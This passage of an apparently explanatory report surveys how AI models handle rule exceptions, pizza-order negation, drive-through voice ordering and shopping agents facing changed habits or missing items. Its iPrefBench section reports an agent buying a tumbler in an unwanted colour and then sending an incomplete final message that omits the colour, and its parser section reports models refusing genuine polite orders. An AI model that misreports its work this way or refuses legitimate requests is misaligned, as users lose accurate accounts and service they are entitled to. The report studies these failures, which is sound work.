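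SafePyramid shows the opposite error. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of GPT-5.5's mistakes on exceptions and found that the most common cause, accounting for 43%, was applying an exception whose condition had not been met. In one conversation, a user asked a chatbot how to moderate videos of religious ceremonies that might involve child abuse. The policy had an exception for users who asked exclusively about the ethics of balancing religious freedom against child welfare. This user asked about that but also wanted detailed operational criteria. GPT-5.5 applied the exception because of the ethics question and overlooked the word "exclusively".

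The two studies may disagree about the usual error because their exceptions differ. The spacecraft conditions are mostly numbers and labelled facts, so it is clear whether a 59-year-old has 1,000 hours, and the difficulty is in combining the conditions. In the other study, deciding whether a conversation is "exclusively" about ethics takes judgment, and a phrase that looks relevant can mislead a model.

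Models can also write exceptions that are too broad. Batzoglou gave eleven models small logical puzzles in which some objects broke a general rule, and asked them to define the exceptions so that they covered as few objects as possible. On new examples, the definitions often exempted more objects than necessary or stopped working altogether. An agent that infers from past orders who is exempt from a rule could make a similar mistake.

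A third error is to reverse the exception. In one case from *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), unpaid fees accrue interest unless there is a written agreement to hold off collecting them. The scenario contains only an email promising to draft such an agreement, so interest is due. The model found the right rule and recognized that there was no agreement, but concluded that the lack of an agreement stopped the interest.

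Yu and colleagues don't report how often models reverse exceptions in this way. Across eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rules with an added exception had the lowest success rate of the six types tested, at 34.6%, but this was only about one percentage point below rules with an added negation. Models had to pick out the relevant rules from a pool of 200 before applying them, so the rate includes many failures to find the rule. The researchers switched off reasoning wherever they could, which probably lowered the scores.

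### Have newer models closed the gap?

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made no mistakes applying the spacecraft law, and by April 2026 both also had perfect scores on the original insurance scenarios.

Simpson and colleagues responded by writing 20 harder insurance scenarios. Opus 4.7 got 18 right and Sonnet 4.6 got 19. GPT-5.4 got 19 at its default setting, where it answered without extended reasoning, and all 20 when set to reason briefly. With so few scenarios, these differences mean little.

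Every model except GPT-5.4 with reasoning got one scenario wrong. The claim was for damage done only to reach a defective part. The policy restores cover for such damage on large projects, but only if the claim meets an earlier condition, which this one didn't. The other models approved it anyway. They wrongly applied an exception, whereas the error in the older results was to ignore one.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and nine other leading models in June 2026 and found that long policies were still difficult. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.5 more on policies with exceptions than on those without. Running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, which lets a model work through a task in steps, raised its share of exactly correct lists from 33% to 41% on a smaller set of policies with exceptions. None of these studies covers the stronger models released since then.

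### Do legal rules tell us about ordinary requests?

Rules with the same structure are common outside the law. *RuleWeaver* gives the example of a shop that refunds items within seven days, does not refund opened items, but still refunds defective ones. A customer who returns opened, defective headphones on day three should get a refund. On day ten, the answer is unclear, because the policy doesn't specify whether a defect overrides only the ban on opened items or the time limit as well. An agent can ask which reading is intended, but a solver wouldn't remove the ambiguity, since whoever writes the formula has to choose one reading.

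*Test, then Route* (2026) lists simpler rules, with one condition and two outcomes, from the instructions companies give to models. One such rule is to flag an order if its total exceeds a limit and otherwise approve it. The paper's experiments don't cover rules that combine several conditions, so they can't show whether models handle everyday exceptions better than legal ones.

Most personal requests are shorter and less nested than the rules in these benchmarks. *RuleWeaver*'s finished rules average 71 words, while "vegetarian for everyone except Priya" has five. The perfect scores on the citizenship scenarios, and the small difference Chen and colleagues found between no exception and one, suggest that current models would usually apply a single clear exception correctly.

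In other ways, an agent's job is harder. The spacecraft test supplied every fact in a labelled field, but an agent would have to find out that a cheese is vegan or that a parcel has been opened. A request can also contain several rules, such as "no peanuts in anything" and "vegetarian for everyone except Priya", and the agent has to attach the exception to the right one. Models struggled to do this in long policies, but none of these studies tested whether they make the same mistake in a request of one or two sentences.

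## Do changes to a standard order survive into the final order?

Food orders often include several changes in a sentence or two, so they show whether short requests also lead to mistakes. Most changes survive into the final order, but they account for a large share of the mistakes. When a small Qwen model converted pizza orders into records, it made an undetectable mistake with a negated item in about 5% of orders with its worst output format and 0.2% with its best. In 2025, customization problems caused about six in ten wrong orders at drive-throughs with AI order-takers.

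### How a sentence becomes a record

A parser is a program that converts a sentence into a structured record that ordering software can process. Arkoudas and colleagues illustrate their PIZZA dataset with the order "one medium-size pizza with peppers and ham but no onions". Its record is a tree:

```
ORDER
└─ PIZZAORDER
   ├─ NUMBER: 1
   ├─ SIZE: MEDIUM
   ├─ TOPPING: PEPPERS
   ├─ TOPPING: HAM
   └─ NOT
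      └─ TOPPING: ONIONS
```

The dataset puts the onions in their own branch under NOT, inside the branch for the pizza they apply to. In an order for two pizzas, a parser that attached the onion branch to the wrong pizza would take the onions off that one instead. How much NOT covers also matters. For a pineapple and bacon pizza "without the extra cheese", the dataset puts the whole phrase "extra cheese" under NOT, so the ordinary cheese stays. A parser that put only "cheese" there would remove all the cheese.

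Some of these mistakes affect the customer more than others. If the parser drops the whole NOT branch from the order above, the pizza will probably still come without onions, but a supreme pizza, which usually includes onions, would come with them. If the parser drops NOT but keeps the topping, it orders the onions that the customer refused. The dataset's scoring counts all of these mistakes as equally wrong because the whole tree must match, except for the order of the branches.

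A hand-written grammar generated PIZZA's 2.5 million training orders, but people wrote the 1,357 test orders, mostly by rewording generated orders and otherwise by making up their own. The test orders include negations such as "hold the onions". The grammar could parse only 68% of the test orders. BART, an older language model trained only on the grammar's output, got 79% right in 2022. When BART succeeded and the grammar failed, it was usually because the order used an unexpected wording for a topping, a size or a negation.

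### Six ways to write the same order

The record doesn't have to be a tree of labels. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, published in November 2026, Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned two small models to write it in six formats. The models were Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 800 million parameters, and LFM2.5-350M, with 350 million. All six formats contain the same information, and software can convert each one back into the original tree. This is how they represent a pizza with pepperoni and extra cheese:

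| Format | How it writes the order | Tokens (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Full labels | Nested brackets, as in `(PIZZAORDER (NUMBER 1) ...)` | 38 |
| JSON | A standard data format with braces and quotation marks | 33 |
| Short labels | Nested brackets with single-letter labels | 25 |
| Key=value | `pizza n=1 extra=cheese topp=pepperoni` | 13 |
| Symbols | `p 1 +cheese pepperoni` | 8 |
| Words | `pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni` | 7 |

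The researchers trained each model in each format with five sizes of training pool, and repeated every combination five times with different random samples. This produced 300 training runs, each tested on the 1,357 human-written orders. Every order had one of four outcomes:

- **Correct (A):** the record matches what the customer ordered.
- **Silent error (S):** the record is valid but wrong.
- **Unparseable (D_parse):** the software can't read the output.
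- **Refused (D_refuse):** the model rejects a genuine order.

The four rates add up to 1. The software can detect an unparseable output or a refusal and ask the customer again, but it can't detect a silent error, so the kitchen makes the wrong food.

These are Qwen's results with the largest training pool. The last column follows from the study's breakdown of silent errors by type:

| Format | Correct | Silent error | Unparseable | Refused | Silent negation errors |
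|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full labels | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| JSON | 81.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Short labels | 75.2% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Key=value | 85.9% | 11.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| Symbols | 79.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| Words | 87.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 0.2% |

Switching from full labels to words cut Qwen's silent error rate from 10.3% to 4.5% and LFM2's from 17.9% to 10.0%. The difference was statistically significant for both models at every pool size. It was largest when training data was scarce. With a pool of 1,000 orders, Qwen's silent error rate was 17.0% with full labels and 5.6% with words.

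But most of the improvement came from silent errors becoming visible as unparseable outputs. Qwen's share of correct orders rose by less than two percentage points, which could be chance, while its share of unparseable outputs rose by four. This still helps a restaurant that can ask the customer to repeat the order. Forcing the model to produce only valid records, as some systems do, would eliminate the unparseable outputs but might turn some of them back into silent errors. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this.

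The JSON results matter because many agents write their tool calls in JSON. With JSON, Qwen made a silent error in 14.9% of orders, about a third of which involved negation. Both models are far smaller than those behind most commercial agents, and the researchers caution that format may have less effect in larger models.

### Why "no onions" is safer than a symbol

The symbol format (`!onions`) and the word format (`no onions`) allow the clearest comparison because they have the same structure and almost the same length. Qwen made silent negation errors in about 2.5% of orders with symbols and 0.2% with words. For LFM2, the rates were about 3.7% and 0.6%.

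In the word format, the model leaves out "no" less often than it leaves out the exclamation mark, but after either mistake the recorded order includes onions. Ahmed and colleagues point out that customers also say "no onions", so the model can repeat a familiar phrase. With the other formats, it has to translate the phrase into a notation. This fits the earlier finding that models reliably reproduce "not" when they translate between languages.

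Familiar words seem to explain the word format's higher accuracy, although the researchers did not examine the models' internal activity to confirm this. The number of tokens does not explain it. For LFM2, the word format is slightly longer than the symbol format but still produced more correct orders. Replacing the full labels with single letters shortened the output but lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

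They conclude that silent errors fell mostly because negation was handled better. For Qwen, this is true when words replace symbols, with negation accounting for about 60% of the drop. When words replace full labels, negation accounts for only about 30%, and a larger part comes from fewer errors in which one value replaced another.

### "With cheese, wait no cheese"

PIZZA contains no self-corrections, so a model trained only on its orders has no examples of a customer changing their mind. To prevent mistakes like the contradictory cheese order described earlier, Ahmed and colleagues made their own examples in three steps:

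1. Take an order and its correct record from the training data.
2. Edit the record, for instance by changing the size from large to small.
3. Add words to the order that express the same change, such as "no, make that a small".

The edited record serves as the right answer, so nobody has to label the new example by hand. The corrections included swapping or removing an item, changing a number or a drink, cancelling something and starting again. The researchers also added decoys, in which a typical correction phrase changes nothing. These matter because a phrase like "hold on" can introduce a correction but can also mean something else. In one PIZZA order, "hold on pesto" means "leave out the pesto".

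To find out whether the models had learned more than a list of phrases, the researchers kept a quarter of the correction phrases out of training, then tested the models on 600 orders that used only those phrases. With the word format, Qwen applied the correction in 85.0% of these orders and got the whole order right in 75.3%. In about one order in ten, it made the requested change but got something else wrong. LFM2 applied 77.7% of the corrections and got 62.6% of the orders entirely right.

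Qwen scored five to nine percentage points higher on phrases it had seen in training, so it had partly learned the wording. The type of correction mattered more, since with the word format Qwen got 81% of orders right when the size changed but only 60% when the drink changed. The cheese example came out right in all 60 runs with the largest training pool, but it was a single sentence that the researchers already knew about.

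### The price of refusing

A parser trained only on orders treats every input as an order. One such model interpreted "hehe hehe" as an order for a pizza. To prevent this, 30% of the training examples in every run were inputs the model should refuse, such as chatter, gibberish and requests for food that wasn't on the menu. The model had to refuse the whole input if any part of it was not an order. The trained models refused new examples of such inputs 96% to 99% of the time.

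The models also refused some genuine test orders. Depending on the format, Qwen refused 2.1% to 5.4% of them and LFM2 refused 6.3% to 10.1%. Many of the refused orders were polite or chatty, such as one from someone "having a bunch of people over tonight". With the word format, Qwen refused 6.1% of genuine orders that contained a greeting, "please" or "thanks", and 2.6% of the others. The training grammar never produced such phrases. More natural training examples might reduce these refusals, but the researchers left this for future work.

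Every run included the refusal training, so the study can't show how many silent errors the training prevented or whether it made the models less accurate overall.

### What happens at the drive-through

People typed the test orders in PIZZA. At a drive-through, the software also has to recognize "no pickles" over engine noise, and the kitchen then has to follow the order as recorded.

Restaurant chains already use voice ordering widely. Revell (2026) reports in *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* that Taco Bell had it at more than 890 US restaurants by July 2026. Earlier systems had a poor reputation. McDonald's ended a trial with IBM in 2024 after a series of errors, including an order for ice cream topped with bacon, according to United Nations University's *When AI Takes Your Order*.

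The best outside evidence comes from Intouch Insight, a company that sells mystery shopping to restaurant chains. Its shoppers place orders unannounced and check what they receive, so its accuracy figures include the kitchen's mistakes as well as the order-taker's. Intouch Insight names the chains in its studies but not the language models behind their ordering systems.

| Shopping visits | Accuracy at AI locations (120 visits) | Accuracy in the main drive-through study |
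|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 83% | 89% (from 2024) |
| June and July 2025 | 83% | 87% |
| June and July 2026 | 91% | 89% |

The January visits, reported in Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences* (2025), come closest to measuring how often changes to an order survive, because every shopper had instructions to customize the order. Accuracy was 83%, so about 20 of the 120 orders were wrong. Intouch Insight attributes 65% of these errors, or about 13 orders, to the AI's failure to handle the customization. On this estimate, around 11% of the changes were lost. No shoppers placed plain orders with the AI, so the study doesn't show how much the customizations added to the error rate.

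Customization was again the main problem in Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025), accounting for 62% of the wrong orders at AI locations. Human order-takers also have trouble with changes. In the main study, requests about ice alone accounted for 51% of the wrong orders.

Employees took over from the AI in about a fifth of the AI visits that summer, most often because it couldn't handle a customization, answer a question or deal with an unavailable item. Of these orders, 95% were accurate, compared with 81% of those the AI took alone. The orders that employees took over were probably harder than average, which makes the result more impressive, but there were only about 25 of them.

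### Has the AI improved since then?

Order accuracy at drive-thrus with AI ordering rose from 82.5% to 90.8% between the summers of 2025 and 2026, according to Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026). Orders at these locations were also more accurate than employee-led orders at the same brands, according to a companion page, Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026).

The increase is ten more correct orders out of 120, which is only borderline evidence of a real change. The 2026 figure of 90.8% also measures the accuracy of restaurants that use voice AI, not of the AI itself, because it includes visits where the AI played little or no part. The AI took some or all of the order on 92 of the 120 visits and completed the order on 77. Such figures have fluctuated before, with an earlier Intouch Insight study reporting 95% accuracy when shoppers believed they were talking to an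 AI.

In a complaint from 2026, a shopper wanted chili instead of the fries that came with a combo meal. The AI kept the fries and apparently added the chili as an extra side, which the shopper had to pay for.

### Company figures and handoffs

Two figures from restaurant chains and their suppliers cover many more orders, but neither separates modified orders from plain ones. QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026) repeats a company claim of a 98% success rate on more than a million orders a week. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the chain's system takes 1.1 million orders a month and that the share needing help from staff has halved since January. This second figure measures handoffs, which are a poor guide to accuracy.

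The January 2025 visits show why. There were 40 at each chain:

| Chain | Visits where an employee stepped in | Accurate orders |
|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 3% | 78% |
| Taco Bell | 30% | 93% |
| Wendy's | 33% | 80% |

Bojangles had by far the fewest handoffs (3%) and the lowest accuracy (78%). With so few visits, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but they give no reason to treat a low handoff rate as a sign of correct orders. A system may hand off few orders because it doesn't detect its errors. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* cites the handoff rate as evidence that the Bojangles system is mature but doesn't mention its accuracy.

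Bojangles now reports a 98% success rate, which is close to the 97% of visits in January 2025 that needed no employee. If "success" means the AI finished the order without help, the rate could be 98% even if many orders were wrong.

McDonald's plans to check orders at the window as well. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Fired Its AI. Now It’s Back With Google’s* (2026) reports that the company's new Google-powered system, ArchIQ, had handled a million transactions at five test locations by June 2026. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) reports that the system will also weigh bags before they leave the restaurant, and that the US rollout starts in 2027. If the scale compares each bag's weight with the recorded order, it could catch a missing burger but not a change that the AI never recorded.

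Customers also adapt to these systems, which makes accuracy figures harder to interpret. For *Conversational AI Agents in Drive-Thrus*, Google researchers de Jong, Min and Lai visited three restaurants that were testing Google's ordering agent between November 2023 and December 2024. Employees listened to the orders through headsets and stepped in when the agent made a mistake, so some errors never reached the final order. Regular customers had learned to name one item at a time and pause before the next. The researchers also suggest that some customers may have left out modifications because they didn't trust the agent to handle them. If so, a system's accuracy could look better because customers were asking for fewer changes.

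## What do agents do when the usual choice is overridden or unavailable?

Agents can usually carry out the steps of a request, but they often pick something the user didn't want. On a set of phone tasks published in October 2026, Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the required actions, such as booking a table, but got everything right in 47.7% of the tasks. Agents ask more questions when an item is out of stock than when they have to notice for themselves that something has changed.

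### Three reasons not to repeat the usual order

A customer at a drive-through states every change within one order. An agent that works from a user's past behavior also has to decide whether that behavior is still a good guide. It can stop being one for three reasons:

| What has changed | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The request | A user who normally takes cheap rides asks for a premium one | Follow the request and keep the user's other habits |
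| The habit | A user who long chose window seats has recently booked aisle seats | Follow the recent habit |
| The supply | The user's usual tumbler is out of stock in their color | Tell the user, then buy a substitute they accept or stop |

When a user substitutes something for their usual choice, agents can get the new detail right but fail to follow the user's other habits. In one phone task, a user asked for a table somewhere nice and was "in the mood for Japanese this time". The agent found a suitable Japanese restaurant but left the seating as "No Preference", although this user chose a seat type for every reservation and usually sat at the bar in such places.

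### How iPrefBench works

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps. The phone belongs to a fictional user, Jordan Avery, whose history of 3,051 events includes past orders, rides and messages. The agent receives the whole history as text.

Each request leaves out some details, and human reviewers checked where the agent could find them. Some are inferable from the history, such as the user's usual restaurant. Others are ask-only, meaning that only the user knows them, such as the number of people coming tomorrow. The agent can ask a question at any point, and Claude Sonnet 5 answers as Jordan, instructed to reveal only what the agent asks for.

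A task counts as a success only if the agent completes every action and makes every choice correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 also judges the results, and its verdicts on whole tasks matched those of human annotators 97% of the time in a sample of 100 runs.

| Agent | Whole tasks correct | Actions completed | Inferable choices correct | Ask-only choices correct | Ask-only details the agent asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
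| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 92% | 76% | 51% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 83% | 74% | 42% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 79% | 69% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 86% | 73% | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32% | 78% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 80% | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26% | 78% | 62% | 29% | 21% |

Every agent did worse on ask-only choices, mainly because it rarely asked. The tasks contained 0.89 ask-only choices on average, but the agents asked 0.08 to 0.35 questions per task.

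Kimi K3 asked about only 16% of the details but got 39% of the ask-only choices right. The two figures are averaged differently, but a gap this large suggests that many of its correct choices were lucky guesses. Guessing would probably work more often in daily life, because the reviewers tried to pick answers that differed from the app's prefilled values.

### Results for the three cases

Ning and colleagues' benchmark includes 11 tasks in which the request contradicts a habit, 10 in which the habit has changed, and 13 in which the preferred item is unavailable. In the first two groups, agents chose correctly less often than on the benchmark as a whole, but their action scores did not fall comparably. They still completed bookings and purchases, but got the details wrong.

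When an item was unavailable, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions, and every agent got more of the choices that required asking the user right. An empty search result is easy to notice, but nothing on the screen shows that a habit is out of date. Even at 2.3 times the overall average of about 0.2 questions per task, agents would ask only about one question every two tasks.

These groups are too small for precise comparisons. In a group of ten, a single task changes an agent's success rate by ten percentage points, and one badly designed task would affect all seven agents. Ning and colleagues also compare the groups with the full benchmark rather than with the same requests when the habit still holds or the item is in stock, so some of the difference in success rates may come from other differences between the tasks.

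### When the habit has changed

One iPrefBench user asked the agent to start recording "my usual morning workout". The user had often run in the morning, but had switched to bike rides over the past month. The agent saw many runs in the history and started recording a run.

A much larger test shows the same tendency in conversation. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 4,245 multiple-choice questions about simulated users, each with six months of chat history. Some users' preferences changed after a life event, such as becoming a chief executive. The conversation about the event never stated the new preference, although later conversations sometimes reflected it.

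All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their mistakes on these questions had been spread evenly across the wrong options. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points, so a user can help a lot by stating a change directly, for example "I cycle now".

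The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered incorrectly without the history. The questions also test how to reply to a user, not what to buy.

An agent shouldn't assume that every life event changes the user's habits. In the same study, 160 people rated their preferences before and after events they had planned, such as a new experience. Large changes in several related preferences followed only 17.5% of the events.

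The way an agent stores its memories can make it harder to stop acting on a user's old preferences. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows a user who stopped wanting spicy food and pork. An agent that kept a running summary crossed out the old preferences, but one that retrieved the past text most similar to the current request had no way to rank them lower.

### What agents do when an item is missing

Ning and colleagues describe three ways in which agents mishandled unavailable items.

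One response is silent substitution, where the agent chooses something else without telling the user. In one case, a user asked for a new insulated tumbler to replace an old one, which the history showed was a 40-ounce Stanley in Cream. The agent found the right model, noted that Cream might be out of stock and that Rose Quartz was selected, and tapped "Buy Now" to see what would happen. It went on to place the order, though the user would have accepted black as a substitute for Cream. In its final message, the agent said it had reordered the tumbler but didn't mention the color.

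This is a silent error, because an order for a Rose Quartz tumbler is valid. The final message was also accurate but incomplete, so the user would probably not notice the mistake until the parcel arrived.

In another task, the user wanted the same ribeye steak as in an earlier Costco order. When the store had none, the agent tried ten different searches, looked through the meat section twice, and ran out of steps with an empty cart. The user would have accepted a New York strip steak from another store. The prompt given to all the agents may have encouraged this persistence by instructing them to keep trying alternatives until they had fully completed the goal. Stopping is the right response, however, when the user would accept no substitute.

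The third agent skipped the missing item without asking about a replacement. It was putting together a weekly grocery order that had always included orange chicken, found none, and moved on to the gnocchi. The user would have been happy with grilled chicken strips.

When several replacements are suitable, an agent may choose one for the user. In *No Action Without a NOD* (2026), a customer service agent changed an order to one of two suitable waterproof 4K products without asking which one the customer wanted.

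### The unnoticed default and the silent guess

Ning and colleagues read all the failed runs of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B and sorted the wrong choices by where the missing detail was and whether the agent realized there was something to decide.

| | The agent didn't notice the choice | The agent noticed but chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user knew the detail | Silent default: it booked a trip on the dates the app had filled in | Silent guess: it assumed that a ride "with friends" meant at most four people, but there were five |
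| The detail was in the history | Missed inference: it ignored the user's seating habit | Wrong inference: it recorded a run after the user had switched to cycling |

At least one of these errors appeared in 89% of Claude Sonnet 5's failed runs and 84% of Qwen's. The two wrong choices about ask-only details, silent guesses and silent defaults, need different remedies. A rule about when to ask could help with silent guesses, because the agent has already noticed the missing detail. Qwen often considered asking in its written reasoning before it guessed. The rule would not help with silent defaults, because the agent never treats the travel dates as a decision.

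Pre-filled values strongly influence agents even in very simple tasks. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had agents choose between two products in each of six categories in a simulated grocery store. In one condition, the store had already selected one product in each pair, and the researchers varied which one. Agents kept the selected product about 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% with high reasoning, compared with the 50% expected if the selection had no effect.

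Reasoning helped some of the six models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, more than others. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 84% of the selected products without reasoning and 48% with it, so reasoning removed the effect entirely. A smaller model in the same family changed less.

The agents in this experiment made no mistakes, because the user had expressed no preference between the products. The results show that agents readily accept a default when nothing in the request opposes it, but they don't show whether a default would also override a request for "the usual" or "not the pink one". In *SusBench* (2025), which tests agents on manipulative website designs, both agents and human participants avoided preselected options less than half the time.

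### Asking before the agent starts

Ning and colleagues tried a simple remedy. Before opening any app, the agent read the request and the history, listed the details it couldn't settle, and asked the user about them.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | With questions first | Qwen3.8-27B | With questions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks correct | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Ask-only choices correct | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
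| Inferable choices correct | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Ask-only details the agent asked about | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Share of its questions that were needed | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

As a result, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 19 more of the 130 tasks. Nearly all the improvement came from ask-only choices, which suggests the model can identify many of the gaps when it has to look for them.

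The drawback was a large number of unnecessary questions. The percentages imply that, across the 130 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 asked roughly 20 unnecessary questions before the change and roughly 130 after it, or about one per task. These include repeated questions and questions that the history already answered. Qwen improved less but remained more selective about when to ask.

Asking questions at the start also can't resolve every problem. An agent that hasn't opened the store doesn't know that the Cream tumbler is unavailable, so it would need to ask about every possible shortage or ask again later. Ning and colleagues give only overall scores for this remedy, so we can't tell from them how much it helps with missing items.

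Giving the agent more history doesn't solve the problem either. With the full history instead of none, Qwen got far more of the inferable choices right, but the share of details it asked about, among those it could learn only by asking, fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. The history seems to have encouraged it to guess details that couldn't be inferred from it.

### When the user has a second choice

Two other benchmarks test whether an agent can find out what the user would accept instead. *ACCORD* (2026) has 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios. In some, no available option meets the user's preference, such as strawberry protein powder, but the user would accept a fallback, such as vanilla. The simulated user reveals the fallback only after the agent reports the problem.

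| Model | Shopping: ordinary unstated preferences | Shopping: fallbacks | Travel: ordinary unstated preferences | Travel: fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

A score of 1 means the agent met every preference of that type. The table covers only runs in which the agent finished the task. All the models date from 2025.

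The paper concludes that fallbacks are among the hardest preferences for every model. The travel results support this, but the shopping results are weaker evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the user no message in at least half of its completed shopping runs, yet it scored 0.67 on fallbacks, so many of its purchases must have matched the fallback by luck. Luck is less likely in the travel scenarios, because each fallback comes with a decoy that meets all the user's other preferences and fails only the fallback.

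*ACCORD* also tested a prompt that made the model state before each step whether it had an unresolved question for the user. The prompt didn't consistently improve performance. On fallbacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell slightly in shopping and stayed the same in travel. These results are compatible with the gains on iPrefBench, where the models were newer and had to search the request for gaps in a separate step.

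*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) adapts tasks that an agent could complete alone so that the agent has to consult the user. In 102 of the 516 tasks, the request is impossible as stated, for example because an email address doesn't exist or an alarm would have to ring at a time that has already passed. An agent succeeds if it asks about the problem and then reaches the right end state.

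Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each succeeded on 61.8% of the impossible requests when they acted by writing code, but on 25.5% and 28.4% when they used ordinary tool calls. The software around a model therefore has a large effect on how well it handles these requests.

Chen and colleagues then varied what GPT-5.5 could learn from the user. When the user refused to answer, the model completed 8.8% of the impossible requests, so guessing rarely worked. It completed 80.4% when it received the answers in advance, compared with 61.8% when it had to ask for them. The difference is a rough measure of how much having to ask lowered its completion rate.

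Both models recognized impossible requests more often than ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 4.7 asked the necessary question in 81% of the impossible tasks and 62% of the ambiguous ones, and GPT-5.5 did so in 80% and 51%, respectively. This fits the iPrefBench finding that agents respond better when the obstacle is visible.

Asking wasn't always enough, though. Claude Opus 4.7 asked the right question in 81% of the impossible tasks but succeeded in only 62%, so it failed about a quarter of the tasks where it asked. In one failure that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent incorporates the user's answer but drops an earlier part of the request.

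An agent can forget even a fallback that the user gave at the start. In an example from *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), a customer wanted to exchange a keyboard for one with colored backlighting, or with no backlight if that was unavailable. The paper's own agent followed the fallback and asked for confirmation. A standard agent tried to order the unavailable keyboard, got an error, and lost track of the fallback.

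### When should an agent substitute, ask or stop?

An agent should ask the user a question when the answer is worth more than the interruption. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bases a method on this principle. A simplified version of that method can help an agent decide whether to ask when an item is unavailable.

Let p be the probability that the user would accept a particular substitute, g the benefit if they do, and l the loss if they don't. Buying nothing counts as 0. Without asking, the agent can expect pg − (1 − p)l from buying the substitute, or 0 from stopping. If it asks first, it buys only when the user agrees and can expect pg. The question is therefore worth

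pg − max(0, pg − (1 − p)l) = min(pg, (1 − p)l).

Here are four cases with invented numbers, where g is 10 and a question costs the user 1:

| Situation | p | l | Value of asking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user named this fallback | 0.98 | 15 | 0.3 | Substitute |
| Another color, free returns | 0.60 | 2 | 0.8 | Substitute |
| Another color, no returns | 0.60 | 15 | 6.0 | Ask |
| The user wrote "no replacement" | 0.02 | 15 | 0.2 | Stop |

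The last case occurs in Jordan Avery's history, where a grocery order marks the ice cream cones "no replacement". In the two cases where the agent substitutes, it should still say so in its final message, which takes little effort and gives the user a chance to return the item. The calculation is weak because the agent has to estimate p, and an agent that never notices the choice of color acts as if p were 1.

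People want agents to ask them more often than this table might suggest. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, had 15 people play shoppers and decide how much an agent could do without checking with them. Even when the item suited the shopper, had a normal price and could be returned, participants withheld permission to buy it without confirmation in 37 of 63 answers. Participants often disagreed with one another, so no single threshold for asking would suit everyone.

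The 16 models in the same study were much less cautious. Their instructions said that the user didn't want to be contacted unless necessary. When told that an item was a poor match for the user's taste, they still went ahead with it 89% of the time, but they almost never did (0.4%) when the price was 20% above the user's stated limit. An explicit limit such as "only in Cream or black" might therefore work better than relying on the agent to infer what the user would dislike, although Shimizu and colleagues tested explicit limits only for prices.

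An agent also has to decide how long to look for the original item before asking the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compares the burden of one more search with its expected benefit. That benefit is q(k) × (η + w/a), where q(k) is the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures, η is the burden on the user of answering a question, w is the burden of waiting one period for a reply, and 1/a is the expected number of periods until the reply. When a question is easy for the user to answer, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. In the ribeye task, searches for "ribeye", "steak" and "beef" had already failed to find one, so another search was unlikely to succeed and asking about other cuts would have been more useful.

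## How much do these errors cost in multi-step tasks?

Small error rates on single clauses can add up to a high failure rate on whole tasks. If an agent follows each of seven clauses 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it follows all seven in about 70% of tasks. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work governed by long company handbooks, and in July 2026 the best agent got everything right in 36% of its runs.

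### From clauses to whole tasks

With independent mistakes, the chance of getting a whole task right is pⁿ, where p is the success rate on one clause and n is the number of clauses:

| Clauses | 99% per clause | 95% per clause | 90% per clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
| 7 | 93% | 70% | 48% |
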